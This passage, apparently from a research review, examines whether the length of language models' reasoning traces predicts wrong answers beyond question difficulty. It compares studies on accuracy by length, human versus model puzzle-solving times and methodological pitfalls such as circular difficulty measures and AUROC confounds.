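On partially solvable questions, accuracy was highest when z was close to zero or slightly below, and fell on both sides. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost every length, and low on hard ones. Three other models, from the Gemma and DeepSeek families, showed broadly similar patterns, though less clearly in some cases.

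If accuracy peaks at middle lengths, wrong answers vary more in length than right ones, and some are unusually short. An ordinary AUROC for length always ranks longer answers as more likely to be wrong, so these short failures lower it. The 16,384-token limit may explain part of the fall in accuracy among the longest answers, but not the fall among the shortest.

The flat line for easy questions is much weaker evidence. Of the GSM8K questions that were easy for Qwen3-8B, 94% had 64 right answers out of 64, and length can't predict errors on a question with no errors. For the 1.7B model, the figure was 84%. Hard questions have a similar problem, since there are few right answers to predict. To show that length is uninformative on easy questions, He and colleagues would have to calculate an AUROC within each easy question that has some errors.

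He and colleagues also use a version of the median split in training. For each question, they compare the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of 16 samples, then reward short answers if the shorter half did better and long answers if the longer half did. The equal accuracy in Hägele and colleagues' two halves may therefore hide opposite effects on different questions. But the direction for a single question is hard to establish. When He and colleagues used only eight of the 16 samples, they got the same direction in only about three-quarters of the cases where the full set had shown one.

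### Comparing questions with similar ratings

Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2-32B on 10,000 questions from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset whose difficulty levels combine several judgments by GPT-4o. Length predicted errors better than chance within every level, including the hardest. They conclude that length must contain at least some information besides difficulty.

Supporting this conclusion would require narrower difficulty levels than DeepMath provides. Suppose a level contains equal numbers of two kinds of question, one with short traces and 80% accuracy and the other with long traces and 60% accuracy. Even if trace length is unrelated to success within each question, it predicts correctness across the level with an AUROC of 0.62.

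The link between length and difficulty may be stronger than usual in OpenThinker2, because its developers used trace length as a measure of difficulty when they chose its training questions. Devic and colleagues think this partly explains why length works so well for this model. In the same test, the traces of its right answers became longer at each higher difficulty level, which supports difficulty as the explanation. Within a level, the errors that length predicts could still come from either difficulty or incoherence.

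### People and models on the same puzzles

People also spend longer on hard problems, so they are a useful comparison. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang reanalyzed published data on people and six open reasoning models attempting the same items. The three tasks were the visual puzzles of H-ARC, intuitive judgments about short physical and social scenes, and questions about how things relate to one another. Wang's regression gave each item its own baseline, to remove whatever makes that item slow for everyone, and compared successful attempts with failed ones.

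The table gives the duration of successful attempts relative to failed attempts at the same item, in time for people and in tokens for models:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
| Relations, people and models analyzed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Relations, analyzed together | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

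Like the models, people spent longer on harder visual puzzles. But for a given puzzle, people who took longer were more likely to solve it. Some of the failures look like people giving up, since the fastest quarter made a median of 16 edits to the answer grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Adjusting for edits roughly halved the difference between successful and failed attempts.

Whether long attempts at an item fail more often therefore depends on when the solver stops as well as on the item's difficulty. Someone who gives up early produces short failures, while a model that continues after its reasoning has gone wrong produces long ones.

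On the visual puzzles, most of the pooled difference in length between successful and failed traces came from differences between puzzles, as the difficulty reading predicts. According to the regression, traces would be about 70% shorter on a puzzle that every model solved than on one that every model failed. On the same puzzle, successful traces were only 21% shorter than failed ones.

The remaining 21% doesn't settle the dispute, because the data contain only one response per model for each item, so any comparison within an item is between different models. If R1 fails a puzzle and writes a long trace while another model solves it quickly, the puzzle may have been harder for R1. The baseline removes only the difficulty that all the models share. The models were also wrong most of the time. QwQ-32B, for example, solved only 20 of the 400 visual puzzles.

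Such estimates can be fragile. On the relational task, where each model made only five to eight errors, the models' failed traces looked longer when Wang analyzed people and models together, but not when Wang analyzed them separately. In the joint analysis, the baselines came mostly from human attempts, which far outnumbered the models' responses. Those baselines don't adjust for items that are hard for models but easy for people, which could explain the difference.

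### Is difficulty a separate explanation?

Several of these tests define a hard question as one the model often gets wrong. Under that definition, difficulty can't explain why the model makes errors. The definition doesn't involve trace length, so the tendency of models to write longer traces on hard questions is still a real finding.

Circular reasoning is harder to avoid when explaining scattered answers. A success rate of 50% on a question means that the model is right in half of its samples, whereas a perfectly consistent model would have a success rate of either 0% or 100% on every question. The questions of medium difficulty in He and colleagues' test are therefore exactly the ones on which the model is inconsistent. Because medium difficulty and a mix of right and wrong answers are the same fact, neither can explain the other.

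A model's own success rate is still the right thing to adjust for when testing whether length helps predict if a particular answer is correct. If two questions have exactly the same success rate, right and wrong samples come from them in the same proportions, so a difference in typical length between the questions cancels out. Any AUROC other than 0.5 must then come from differences within questions. This requires precise estimates of the success rate, and even with 64 samples the standard error is about 0.06 when the rate is 50%. Researchers should also estimate the rate from one set of samples and test length on another, so that the same sampling error doesn't affect both.

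Researchers can test difficulty as an alternative explanation to incoherence only if they measure it without using the model under study, for example through human performance. *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street-level photographs, sorts questions by how long people typically took to answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces at each higher level of human difficulty, and the largest Qwen3-VL model did so less regularly. Two smaller Qwen3-VL models with extra training wrote traces of nearly constant length, despite higher accuracy. Whether traces get longer on hard questions therefore depends partly on the model.

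The difficulty of a problem for people only weakly predicts the length of models' reasoning traces. On Wang's visual puzzles, the rank correlation between the time people took and trace length was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues found that traces were about equally long in the three hardest of the difficulty categories that people had assigned. But the lengths correlated between models, even those from different families.

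That last finding suggests that some questions make language models in general reason longer, for reasons the human ratings don't capture. This favors difficulty as the explanation, if "difficult" means difficult for language models. If the long traces came only from each model's own instability, we wouldn't expect different models to produce them on the same questions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models with similar training could also be unstable on the same questions.

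Another way to measure difficulty is to use the success rate of other models, leaving out the one under study. Agarwal and colleagues' average over eight models is close to this, but it includes the model they were evaluating.

With such a measure, researchers could compare two models that have the same success rate on every question in a set. If one model repeats its wrong answers and the other gives a different one each time, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference. Hägele and colleagues found large differences in error-incoherence between o3-mini and o4-mini on the same software repairs, but the two models weren't equally accurate, so that comparison doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation.

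A test of whether length itself matters would also have to control the length. Wang proposes randomly assigning runs of the same model on the same item to different token limits, with repeated responses at each limit and the same method for getting a final answer. If accuracy rose with the limit, long failed traces could be part of a strategy that improves accuracy on average. If accuracy leveled off while the traces kept growing, the extra reasoning would be contributing little to it. Wrong answers should also be recorded, since accuracy alone can't show whether they become more scattered at higher limits. Bogdan's experiment also assigned lengths at random, but it collected only five responses per condition, enough for only a rough estimate of how answers to any one question vary.
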